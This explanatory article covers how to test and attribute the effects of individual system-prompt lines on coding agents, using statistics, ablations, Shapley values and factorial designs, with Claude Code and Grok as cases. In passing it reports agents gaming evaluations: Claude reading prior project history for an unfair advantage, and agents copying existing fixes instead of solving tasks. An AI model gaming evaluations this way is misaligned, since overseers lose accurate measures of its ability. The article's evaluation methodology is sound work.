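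Anthropic promised several new controls:

- It will run a broad set of evaluations, separately for each model, on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and will continue the line-by-line ablations.
- Any change that might make Claude less capable will go through a waiting period, a larger set of evaluations and a gradual release.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. The word limits, which Anthropic wrote with Opus 4.7 in mind, had also reached Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.
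- More staff will use the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- New internal tools will make prompt changes easier to review, and the company's automated code reviewer will see more of the related code. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.7 that extra code, it found the bug in the original change, while Opus 4.6 didn't.

The first control would probably have caught the problem with the word limits, since Anthropic eventually found it that way. But that control works only if the evaluations include tasks where the harm can appear. A gradual release might have caught the problem with the lower effort setting sooner, because users began complaining soon after it came out.

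The ablations matter most for older instructions. A rule that Anthropic must test every change doesn't cover a line that has been in the prompt for months, and such a line can become harmful with a new model, as Cursor found with its instruction to be thorough.

Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain its product decisions, but it didn't promise to publish the system prompt or announce each edit to it. One commenter quoted by InfoQ wanted at least a notice whenever the prompt changed, because a company's published benchmark results may come from an older version. Without such a notice, users who see Claude's behaviour change still have to extract the prompt to find out whether its instructions changed too.

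## Testing a prompt before and after a change

A developer can test whether a line in a system prompt does harm by comparing an agent's results on the same tasks with and without the line. But an agent's score can move by several percentage points even when nobody has changed anything. In its first evaluations, Anthropic missed the loss caused by its word limits, which it later reported as 3%. If that means percentage points, detecting such a loss reliably takes hundreds or thousands of tasks.

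### The procedure

Suppose a developer wants to add "keep solutions simple" to the prompt of a coding agent that people already use. A careful test would go like this:

1. Write down what the line should change, what losses are acceptable and how large a loss would stop the release. This prevents the developer from picking a flattering measure after seeing the results.
2. Choose tasks on which the line could do harm as well as good, such as redesigns alongside small fixes. Otherwise the line may look safe only because the harm had no chance to appear.
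3. Freeze everything else, including the model version, tools, reasoning effort, scoring, machines and the rest of the prompt. This prevents the line from getting the credit or blame for another change.
4. Run both prompts several times on every task, starting from a clean copy of the project and alternating between prompts. Repeats guard against luck, and alternating guards against changes in the service during the day.
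5. Compare the prompts task by task, so that differences in difficulty between tasks don't hide the effect.
6. Read transcripts, especially where the two prompts led to different outcomes, without knowing which prompt produced which. This catches scoring errors and changes in conduct, and it limits the influence of the reader's expectations.
7. Release the new prompt to a small share of users first, in case the tasks missed something.
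8. Keep the old prompt ready to restore, so that any harm ends quickly.

If a test checks for only one kind of mistake, a prompt can score well while causing the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that testing only whether an agent searches when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Anthropic's evaluations for Claude Code began with narrow areas such as concision and later covered over-engineering. A developer who tests for over-engineering should also test for work that does too little.

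It is hard to keep everything except the prompt the same. Jarmak planned a comparison in which one group of runs used modified copies of the projects and the other used the originals. The tasks differed between the groups despite having the same names, so Jarmak treated the pairing as invalid. Data left over from earlier runs can also distort a comparison. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the project history from previous attempts.

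Reading transcripts can reveal scoring errors. Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at Anthropic found several problems, including a scoring rule that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After the company fixed them and used a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. With a scoring rule like that, an instruction to be concise could appear to cause a serious regression just because the agent rounded its answers.

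### How much scores move by themselves

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much chance affects an agent's score. They ran three open models in two harnesses on the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with ten identical runs for each of 12 configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A developer who runs the old and new prompts once each could therefore easily see a three-point difference even if the added line has no effect.

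Developers sometimes try to remove this randomness by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token. That didn't work here, partly because small rounding differences on the servers can still change which token is most probable. It also changed the agent, so a test at temperature zero would not have measured the agent that developers intended to use. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the bugs at its usual temperature and 20.4% at zero in the same harness.

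Small differences early in a session can grow. In one example from Bjarnason and colleagues, two runs with the same prompt produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and failed to fix the problem, while the second searched a whole directory and succeeded. If the runs had used different prompts, a reader could easily have concluded that one prompt made the agent search too narrowly.

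A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.679 on the same task from the same starting state.

Jarmak describes an apparent improvement that disappeared with repeated runs. In a single run on a small set of tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054, with a lead of 0.300 on one task. Jarmak then ran each configuration three times on five tasks. The overall lead fell to 0.0035 (95% confidence interval −0.0005 to 0.0074), and the difference on the task with the 0.300 lead fell to exactly zero. The original lead arose because the other configuration had one unusually bad run.

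The memory and processing power available to an agent can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares six settings for these resources on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, keeping the model, harness and tasks the same. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the main benefit was fewer crashes, and the differences in score were within the noise. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that needed more memory, which made the benchmark easier. On 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

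Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the setups are known to match. A developer comparing two prompts can avoid most of this problem by running both on the same machines. But an instruction's effect could still depend on the machines' resource limits. If "keep solutions simple" leads an agent to install fewer large packages, it might help under a tight memory limit and do nothing under a generous one. The test should therefore use limits close to those real users have.

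Public benchmarks also contain faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If the prompt didn't affect the outcomes of those tasks, a three-point drop on the sound tasks would appear as a drop of only about two points overall.

### How many tasks a test needs

Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of tasks with the old prompt and 67% with the new one. The number of tasks needed to detect this drop depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong.

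The usual choice is 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, if the prompts were equally good, the test would still report a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, if the fall really is three points, the test would detect it 80% of the time and miss it the other 20%. If each prompt gets its own separate random sample of tasks, the number needed per prompt is about

$$n = \frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,(0.70\times0.30+0.67\times0.33)}{0.03^2} \approx 3{,}760.$$

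The numbers 1.960 and 0.842 are the normal-distribution values for the chosen significance and power. The second bracket measures how much success varies from task to task. The denominator is the square of the fall, so detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many tasks.

Much of the variation comes from some tasks being harder than others. If both prompts attempt the same tasks, the developer can ignore the tasks that both solve or both fail and count only those where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 10% of tasks. Out of every 1,000 tasks, a three-point fall then means that about 65 succeed only with the old prompt and 35 only with the new one. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether a split like that is too uneven to be luck. The number of tasks needed is about

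$$n = \frac{\left(1.960\sqrt{0.10}+0.842\sqrt{0.10-0.03^2}\right)^2}{0.03^2} \approx 870.$$

Each task runs once with each prompt, so this takes about 1,740 sessions, compared with 7,520 for separate samples.

The 10% figure is an assumption and probably a little optimistic. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the strongest model, Devstral-2, solved 76.2% of the bugs at least once in five attempts and 49.1% all five times, so its results were mixed on about 27%. For each of those bugs, 40% to 60% of the pairs of attempts disagree, so two runs with the same prompt would disagree on about 11% to 16% of all the bugs. At that rate, the paired test would need roughly 960 to 1,400 tasks.

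Testing a less consistent agent takes more tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) ran Claude Code with the model DeepSeek V4 Pro three times on 107 planning and optimisation tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on 47 of them and every time on only 14. This implies that two runs disagreed on about 21% of the tasks on average, which would raise the number of tasks needed to about 1,800.

Developers rarely have that many good tasks, but they can run each one several times and average the results. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical noise, detecting a two-point difference takes nine runs of the 500 bugs for each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. By the same formula, a three-point difference takes four runs per prompt, or 4,000 sessions in total. The result would apply only to those 500 bugs, though, so it wouldn't show how the new prompt affects other kinds of work.

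These numbers are compatible with Anthropic's advice that 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures are a great start, because that advice is for new agents, where each change tends to have a large effect. Anthropic adds that mature agents may need more tasks. For a mature agent, running 50 tasks once with each prompt would be almost useless as a statistical test. If the two prompts produced different outcomes on 10% of tasks, only about five tasks would differ. Even if the old prompt won all five, a split that uneven would happen by chance one time in 16, which isn't significant at the 5% level.

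Developers can detect some regressions with fewer tasks if the tasks are easy. Anthropic recommends keeping a set of tasks that the agent nearly always passes, to check that it can still do what it used to do. Results on these tasks vary less, so detecting a fall from 98% to 95% takes about 590 tasks per prompt, even with separate samples. But an instruction that makes an agent slightly less careful may never cause a failure on easy tasks, so a developer also needs some harder ones, even though their results are noisier.

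### False alarms from many evaluations

A developer worried about side effects will want to run many evaluations, since the harm may appear in only one of them. But each extra evaluation is another chance to be fooled. If 20 evaluations each use a 5% significance level, and the new line changes nothing, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%.$$

This assumes that the evaluations are independent. Evaluations that share tasks tend to give false alarms together, so the true chance would usually be lower. Some of the false alarms would be apparent improvements, so the chance of at least one false fall is smaller, about 40%.

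One solution is to divide the 5% by the number of evaluations and require 0.25% significance from each. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real harm harder to detect. The paired example would need about 1,660 tasks per evaluation instead of about 870. A solution that takes less testing is to rerun only the evaluation that raised the alarm, preferably with new tasks, and ignore the original result when judging the new one. If the line has no effect, the second test has only a 5% chance of raising another alarm.

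A developer who finds no overall effect and then checks 20 programming languages separately will probably find one where the results, by chance, appear to have become worse.

### What a study of 288 runs could show

In July 2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* reported an experiment on project instruction files such as AGENTS.md. The experiment used Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python projects. Each agent did each of its tasks three times without the file, three times with the whole file in its prompt, and three times with reference material that it could read when needed. For one project, this material had the same content as the instruction file, but for the other two it was a broader guide, roughly 10 and 18 times as long. Hidden tests checked whether the code was correct.

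| Instructions available | Claude Code, runs passed | Codex, runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 45 (53.3%) | 30 of 51 (58.8%) |
| Whole file in the prompt | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 29 of 51 (56.9%) |
| Files to read when needed | 25 of 45 (55.6%) | 27 of 51 (52.9%) |

The differences are tiny, but the files may still have had an effect. According to the study's simulations, a design with 17 tasks and three repeats would detect even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time. Detecting a 10-point effect with 80% power would take about 120 to 200 tasks. A three-point regression would be far too small to detect reliably with 17 tasks.

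The study also estimates that the true differences are under 10 points for Claude Code and under 15 for Codex. It calls these limits descriptive because they come from so few tasks. Most tasks either always passed or always failed, whatever the instructions. This makes the estimate look stable, but different tasks might have responded more. The results make a very large effect on these projects unlikely, but a moderate one is still quite possible.

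To get around this, the researcher looked separately at four tasks that Codex sometimes passed and sometimes failed. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs (58%) without a file and 5 of 12 (42%) with each kind of instructions, a difference of only two runs.

Going from three repeats to ten with 17 tasks would raise the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%, according to the study's own figures. The study advises adding tasks instead and says that extra repeats barely help, which these figures seem to contradict. New tasks are still better if the developer wants to know about other kinds of work, but repeats are worth having when new tasks are hard to find.

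The file for a project called opshin included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with the file in its prompt, and 1.67 times with files it could read when needed. Sessions also became about a quarter shorter, while the success rate didn't measurably change. The researcher noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, and it appeared in only three of the four tasks compared, so it may not be real. If it is, the warning saved time without detectable harm, and anyone comparing only success rates would have missed it.

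### Changes that success rates miss

A success rate measures whether the final code passed tests. An agent that skips its usual checks will still pass whenever its first attempt is right. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study by Sahoo and colleagues in which 10.7% of successful runs had a poor process, such as blind retries or missing verification. An instruction could raise that share considerably without lowering the success rate, and the harm would appear later, on a task where a check would have caught a mistake.

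An agent can also pass by copying an existing fix. Cursor examined successful runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and found that in 63% of them the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor hid the project history and restricted internet access, the success rate fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. If a developer tested "keep solutions simple" without those restrictions, the agent might pass equally often with the old and new prompts because it was copying the same answers.

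Process measures, which describe what the agent did along the way, can change a lot when the success rate doesn't. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026), agents worked on pairs of projects that differed in how clean the code was. The success rate differed by 0.9 percentage points, but agents made 33.8% fewer returns to files they had already read. The experiment didn't change the prompt, but a prompt change could have the same kind of effect.

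Measures of what an agent read or checked need exact definitions. *RepoMirage* (2026) counts a file as read only if the agent was shown its contents, so listing the names in a folder doesn't count. *SWE-Trail* (2026) records whether the agent ran any check after its last edit, even if the check failed. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) requires a passing test before it counts the work as verified. An agent that runs the tests, sees them fail and stops anyway would meet the *SWE-Trail* definition but not the stricter one.

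For a line such as "keep solutions simple", the most useful measures are probably these:

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before editing | Files whose contents the agent saw before its first edit | A small fix may need only one file |
| Testing | Sessions with a test run after the last edit | A quick test may check very little |
| Early stops | Sessions that end with edited code and no passing test | Some projects have no usable tests |
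| User interruptions | Interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Worried users interrupt sooner |

Process measures can also show a change with fewer sessions. Suppose an agent reads six files on average before editing, with a standard deviation of three. Detecting a fall to five files would take about 140 sessions per prompt, at the same significance and power as before. Detecting the three-point fall in success with separate samples took 3,760 sessions per prompt.

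Automatic counts can be wrong, though. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) examined a program that found edits by searching commands for fixed pieces of text. Some of the commands it counted had changed only temporary files. In ten other cases, a source file's text changed after a command the program hadn't counted as an edit. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* first judged the difficulty of tasks by the number of turns in a session, but Codex reports one turn per session however much it does. It therefore classed every Codex task as trivial and threw out eight hard ones. A developer should compare any automatic count with a few transcripts before trusting it, particularly if the new prompt might change which commands the agent tends to use.

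Process measures work best as reasons to investigate rather than as scores. Anthropic advises against checking that an agent followed a particular sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't expect. An agent that reads fewer files may have become careless or better at finding the right one. If reading falls by a third after a prompt change, the developer can look for tasks where an unread file mattered and test those directly.

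### Finding differences automatically

The method that Pope and colleagues published in May 2026 can find changes that a developer didn't think to count. It compares two versions of a model in five stages:

1. It sorts a large collection of prompts into groups by topic and collects replies to the same prompts from both versions.
2. For each group, a strong model reads about 20 replies from each version and writes a short hypothesis about how they differ.
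3. A cheaper model gets the hypothesis and one new reply at a time, without being told which version wrote it. It gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the reply fits one version or the other.
4. A statistical test checks whether those scores separate the two versions better than guessing would. A correction for the number of hypotheses limits the expected share of false ones among those that pass to 5%.
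5. The strong model summarises the surviving hypotheses as a few themes.

The main measure of success is the chance that the cheaper model ranks two replies, one from each version, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

The researchers first tested the method on differences they had created by adding one of 36 personas to the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The average measure was 0.94 on the topic that had suggested the hypothesis and 0.88 on other topics. On average, 65% of the topic groups led to a hypothesis that identified the right persona. The share ranged from 10% for a persona opposed to LGBTQ rights, which the model did not seem to adopt readily, to 88% for one that wanted to influence the world.

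Pope and colleagues then tried three cases in which the model itself had been changed. In one, they had edited ten facts in Llama 3 8B, including a false one that placed a man's death in Tirana, the capital of Albania. The edited model began bringing up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated replies. On a standard test of the model's attitudes, which measures only whether it would answer yes or no, the average change was about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same topics, they confirmed an average of 41 of 135 hypothesized differences.

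The choice of prompts also mattered when the researchers examined a version of Llama 2 7B trained to forget Harry Potter. They confirmed no differences on prompts about attitudes. On a set of unfinished sentences, mostly about people and professions, they confirmed about ten out of 50, and the changed model more often left blanks or got facts wrong. If they had used only the first set, they would have missed these side effects.

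Only the persona experiment in the paper changed a prompt, and a persona's effects are easy to detect. The method would also miss some effects of general instructions. The strong model is told to concentrate on content more than style, and the replies were at most 112 tokens long, which would hide much of the effect of a brevity instruction. Each reply was a single message with no tools, so the paper doesn't show whether the method can detect a change in how an agent works.

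The method might still be worth adapting. The models could read transcripts, or summaries of which files an agent opened and which tests it ran, instead of short replies. Pope and colleagues themselves suggest extending the method to longer interactions. Proposing and testing a hypothesis cost only 8 to 10 cents, but agent sessions would cost far more to produce and read. Detecting subtle effects would also require more sessions. The researchers estimate that 80 judgements per hypothesis can confirm a difference only if it measures about 0.72 or more, while 400 judgements can confirm one of about 0.60.

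### Gradual release and a way back

Once the new prompt has passed these tests, the developer can give it to a small, randomly chosen group of users while everyone else keeps the old one. Anthropic notes that such A/B tests measure what happens to real users but can be slow and need enough traffic. Users don't do the same task twice, so the developer can't pair the results, and the larger figure of 3,760 applies. If a popular product has 100,000 sessions a day and 4% of them use the new prompt, one day is enough.

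Real sessions are harder to evaluate because nobody scores them, so the developer has to rely on signs such as interruptions, repeated requests, or edits that users undo. These signs are much more informative when the two groups run at the same time. In the session logs behind the spring complaints about Claude Code, interruptions rose while the amount and type of work were also changing. With random groups, those changes would affect both prompts equally. It makes sense to assign groups by user rather than by session, because a person who has just had a bad session may interrupt the next one sooner.

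The developer can store each version of the prompt separately from the program, so that an old prompt can be restored quickly without a new release. Recording the version number in every transcript lets anyone investigating a complaint see which instructions the agent had. It also helps to decide beforehand what would justify restoring the old prompt, such as a 10% rise in interruptions over three days. If the model has changed since the old prompt was in use, the developer should test that prompt again before restoring it, because it may not suit the new model.

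## Tracing a change in behaviour to one instruction

Testing a new prompt against an old one can show that the agent got worse. If the prompts differ in several lines, the test doesn't show which line caused the decline, and a developer who guesses may delete a useful line and keep the harmful one.

The usual next step is to remove one line at a time, as Anthropic did in the ablations that found the 3% loss from its word limits. This is a good way to find out what would happen if the developer deleted that line from that prompt. It's much less reliable for working out how much harm each line does, because lines can interact, meaning that the effect of one can depend on which others are present.

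### Overlapping lines and harmful pairs

Suppose a coding agent fixes 70% of the bugs in a test. A developer adds "keep solutions simple" and "make the smallest change that works", and the success rate falls to 65%. Either line alone would have lowered it to 66%, because the two mean nearly the same thing. Removing either one raises the rate by only one point, so the developer may conclude that neither line matters much, although together they lowered the rate by five points.

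Now suppose the two lines are "read as few files as possible" and "don't ask the user questions". With only one of these lines, the agent can still find out what it needs by asking or reading, but with both it has to guess. The success rate stays at 70% with either line alone and falls to 65% with both. Removing either line therefore recovers all five points, which makes each line seem to have caused the whole loss.

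| | Overlapping lines | Lines harmful only together |
|---|---|---|
| Success with neither line | 70% | 70% |
| Success with either line alone | 66% | 70% |
| Success with both lines | 65% | 65% |
| Gain from removing one line from the pair | 1 point | 5 points |
| Loss from adding one line to the original prompt | 4 points | 0 points |

Adding lines one at a time to the original prompt goes wrong in the opposite direction. The overlapping lines seem to cost four points each, or eight in total, and the lines that are harmful only together seem harmless. To tell the two situations apart, the developer needs the success rate v for all four versions of the prompt:

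$$\text{interaction} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

A result of zero means the two effects are additive. Here the result is +3 points for the overlapping lines and −5 points for the others. The first figure is positive because the second overlapping line does less harm once the first is present.

Overlapping instructions are probably common in real prompts. In Claude Code's prompt, roman01la counted 15 to 20 instructions to do minimal work and only three or four to be thorough. If any one of 15 such lines were enough to make an agent careless, removing a single line would change nothing, and a developer who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that none of them had an effect. Removing the whole group first avoids this mistake. The developer can then put the lines back one by one, but the carelessness will return with whichever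 line goes back first, so the order affects which line appears to be the cause.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a line's effect over all the orders in which a developer could add the lines. With two lines, there are two orders to average. An overlapping line lowers the score by four points if added first and one point if added second, so its Shapley value is (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5. A line that is harmful only in combination with the other line has no effect if added first and lowers the score by five points if added second, so its value is also (0 − 5)/2 = −2.5.

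Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the general formula. For line i in a set N of n lines, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr].$$

C stands for each possible set of the other lines, and |C| is the number of lines in it. The bracket is the effect of adding line i to C, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the lines in C come before line i.

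Shapley values always add up to the total change, which is −5 points here. Lines with the same role get equal shares, and a line that never changes anything gets zero. This is a fair way to divide the harm, but it doesn't show which lines to delete. Each line gets −2.5 points in both examples, although no single addition or deletion changes the success rate by that amount. The developer has to remove both overlapping lines to recover most of the loss. When the lines are harmful only together, removing either is enough, so the developer can keep the more useful one.

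The average can also hide that a line's effect reverses depending on the order in which lines are added. A line that adds five points when it goes in first and subtracts five when it goes in second has a Shapley value of zero, the same as a line that does nothing.

### The eleven-edit patch

roman01la's Box2D test of the patch to Claude Code's prompt shows how easily people can read too much into a comparison of whole prompts. Of the patch's eleven edits, roman01la named three as the most important:

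- Edit 1 replaced the passage containing "Try the simplest approach first" with an instruction to choose an approach that "correctly and completely solves the problem".
- Edit 4 replaced a warning against extra features and refactoring with permission to fix nearby code that contributes to the problem.
- Edit 7 told helper agents to work like "a careful senior developer" instead of telling them not to gold-plate.

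The test can't support this ranking. It produced only two results, one with none of the edits and one with all eleven. Even if the edits never interacted, estimating eleven separate effects and a starting level would take at least twelve results. Edit 1 could account for the whole difference, but so could edits 2 and 3, which said that the advice on brevity didn't apply to the thoroughness of the work. Chance could also account for much of the difference, since each version was run only once.

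Edit 7 changed only the instructions for helper agents, and roman01la doesn't mention whether Claude started any during the port. If Claude started none, edit 7 can't have affected the result.

Testing edit 1 separately wouldn't isolate the effect of the "simplest approach" line either, because the edit also removed "Do not overdo it" and "Be extra concise" and added a demand for correctness and completeness. That demand might improve Claude's work even in a prompt that had never mentioned simplicity.

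The comparison mostly measured how closely each simulation resembled Box2D. The patched version used ten of the engine's constants, up from two in the unpatched version, and divided each time step into four for stability. These are sensible things to look for in a port, but roman01la reports no test of whether either simulation behaved correctly.

The line seems to have been removed by 10 April. That day, a user searched the whole program file for v2.1.100 and reported in a comment on the patch that the text targeted by the first three edits was gone, including "simplest approach first". The other eight edits still worked. Anthropic introduced its word limits six days later, so the public prompt probably no longer contained the "simplest approach" line when they took effect.

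### Testing many lines with few prompts

Eleven edits, each either present or absent, give 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible prompts. Running every prompt on 100 tasks would take 204,800 sessions.

Plackett–Burman designs, which date from 1946, need far fewer prompts than testing every combination of lines. *Causal inference of Plackett-Burman designs in applications* (Chang and Li, 2026) describes them as an economical way to find the few important factors among many at the start of an investigation. In the 12-run design, each run tests one prompt on the whole set of tasks, and twelve prompts can test eleven lines. Each line is present in six prompts and absent from the other six. Its estimated effect is the average score of the prompts with it minus the average score of those without it.

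Testing the full prompt and then removing each of the eleven lines in turn also takes twelve prompts, but it gives much noisier estimates. If the score of each prompt has variance σ², the variance of an estimated effect is

$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2=2\sigma^2 \ \text{ with one-line removal, and } \ \frac{\sigma^2}{6}+\frac{\sigma^2}{6}=\frac{\sigma^2}{3} \ \text{ with the 12-run design.}$$

One-line removal would therefore need about six times as many sessions for the same precision.

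The drawback is that the design mixes each line's main effect (its average effect across the prompts) with interactions between other lines. Suppose two of the eleven lines lower the score by five points when they appear together, and nothing else has any effect. The design correctly gives each of the two a main effect of −2.5 points, but it also gives each of the nine harmless lines an apparent effect of about 0.8 points, some positive and some negative. Many interactions at once could make a harmless line look quite bad.

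The developer can fix this by testing twelve more prompts, each made from one of the first twelve by removing every line it included and adding every line it left out. In the combined results, interactions between pairs of lines no longer distort the main effects.

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, tried a related design on real prompt lines. They had 15 candidate instructions for solving school mathematics problems, such as "Think through this step by step", and put exactly three in each prompt. They tested 21 of the 455 possible prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same 200 problems each time. They also compared several ways of choosing the 21.

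To check the results, the researchers combined the three lines that seemed worst into one prompt and the three that seemed best into another, then tested both on new problems. Without any of the lines, the model solved about 83% of the problems. For eight of the nine selection methods, the "worst" prompt lowered that score by 4.2 to 7.1 points. The most successful "best" prompt raised it by only 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1.6. The screening could find harmful lines but not small benefits, perhaps because the model was already close to its limit.

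The two instructions that most clearly lowered scores were to set up equations and to organise the information in a table. Both sound like good advice for mathematics, so a developer reading the prompt might not have suspected them. These effects were large, however, and an instruction that lowers scores by one or two points would be much harder to find with so few prompts.

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar approach with Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. They tested eight of the 16 possible combinations of four additions to the harness on 17 tasks, three times each. A semantic search tool meant to help the agent find the right terms lowered the average score by 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1. A short reference sheet in the system prompt changed the score by only 0.008. The design could separate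 each addition's main effect from interactions between pairs of additions, but it couldn't separate all of those interactions from one another.

### Every combination of five components

Researchers can test every combination of prompt components if the problem is small enough. In *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026) tried 8,192 prompts on two open models, varying the instructions and worked examples before "3+2=". This was feasible because the model had to produce only one token per prompt. The components' separate effects explained 72% of the variation in one model's performance and 77% in the other's. Much of the remaining variation probably came from interactions between components, because the score was the model's probability of answering "5" and so had no sampling noise.

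Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did this with a simple agent in May 2026. The agent had five optional components, each a block of text in its system prompt:

- Planning told it to plan its search before each action.
- Tool use described the search commands and how to submit an answer.
- Memory told it to keep track of what it had found.
- Structured reasoning gave it a fixed format for thinking through each step.
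- Reflection told it to assess its progress after each result.

All of these except tool use are general instructions. Liu tested all 32 combinations on 100 HotpotQA questions, which require combining several pieces of information. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how closely the agent's answer matches the correct one. The table shows some of the results for two sizes of Llama 3.1.

| Components | 8B model | 70B model |
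|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tool use, reasoning | 0.217 | 0.391 |
| Tool use, reflection | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Tool use, reasoning, reflection | 0.271 | 0.441 |
| All five | 0.210 | 0.372 |

The smaller model did best with tool use alone. When Liu repeated this comparison with ten random seeds, tool use alone averaged 0.233, against 0.177 for all five components (p = 0.023).

The 8B results also include a case where removing one component at a time would mislead a developer. With tool use, reasoning and reflection all included, the score is 0.271. Removing either reasoning or reflection lowers it to about 0.21, so both seem valuable, but removing both raises it to 0.284. The pattern was much weaker over the ten seeds, with scores of 0.220 for all three components, 0.193 and 0.215 after removing one, and 0.233 after removing both. The difference between 0.220 and 0.233 could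 easily be chance.

Whether a component helped or hurt sometimes depended on which others were present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the 8B model's score by 0.068, but adding it to planning, tool use and reflection together raised the score by 0.094. Liu found many such reversals, though none of the 20 largest was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

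Liu also calculated Shapley values from the 32 scores. Tool use had a value of +0.177 and planning −0.029 (95% interval −0.055 to −0.003), so planning lowered the score on average. Liu concludes that the interference is mostly additive, because a statistical model with only the five separate effects explained 91.6% of the variation in the scores. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of that variation, because without it the agent had no instructions for submitting an answer and scored close to zero. The 91.6% is therefore weak evidence about whether the other four components interact.

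Model size made a large difference. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the 8B model's score by 0.072 and raised the 70B model's by the same amount. The best combination beat using all five components together by 32% on the 8B model and 19% on the 70B model. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the margin was 40% for the 3B model and 8% for the 7B model. Claude Haiku 4.5, tested on only eight combinations, scored 0.396 with tool use and 0.398 with all five components.

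This suggests that more capable models tolerate extra instructions better. However, the 70B result comes from a single seed and wasn't significant, and the models differ in more than size. Instructions of a sentence or two also changed how often GPT-5.4 mini edited correct code, so newer models can still be sensitive to them.

The effect of the components also depended on the task. On school mathematics problems, the 8B model solved 43% with tool use, reasoning and reflection, 24% with all five components, and 22% with tool use alone. Even within HotpotQA, no single component caused every failure. Liu examined 19 questions that the agent answered well with tool use alone and badly with all five components. On 13 of them, the agent still answered well with at least one added component but not with another.

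### The three lines that xAI named

In July 2025, xAI blamed specific prompt lines after its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a code update late on 7 July had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours.

xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" and found three "operative lines". One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

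According to xAI, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in some cases to be engaging, and to reinforce views already present in a thread, including hate speech. The company singled out the instruction about tone and context. That explanation is plausible, since a reply that copies the tone of a hateful post can easily be hateful too. It's also an example of how an ordinary request about style can affect what a model will say.

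xAI's statement didn't include the results of the ablations. It doesn't give the number of trials, the posts used, the method of scoring, or how often Grok misbehaved with and without each line. It also doesn't say whether xAI removed the lines separately or together. Each line may have done harm by itself, or the three may have overlapped, or they may have been dangerous only in combination. A developer who wants a chatbot to "reply just like a human" would need to know which.

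Musk had also announced a significant improvement to Grok a few days before the incident. If the ablations all used the updated system, they could still have identified the harmful lines, but those lines might have been less harmful before the update. xAI removed the old code and said it was publishing the new system prompt, which lets outsiders read Grok's instructions but not check the diagnosis.

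### Other changes, wording and position

Outside a controlled test, the prompt is rarely the only thing that changes. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes two studies of an agent that helped people reflect on their careers. The researchers rewrote the system prompt between the studies because participants in the first had found the agent repetitive. The model and activities stayed the same, but the participants were different, so the paper doesn't attribute the change in the agent's behaviour to the prompt alone.

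Users of Claude Code have an even harder time tracing a change in behaviour to one instruction. One user compared v2.1.100 with v2.1.112 and listed many prompt changes, including shorter guidance on tools, new rules about comments, and the removal of an instruction to read code before changing it. Someone who updated and noticed that Claude was reading less might suspect the missing instruction, but would have to rule out the other prompt changes, as well as any change of model or reasoning effort.

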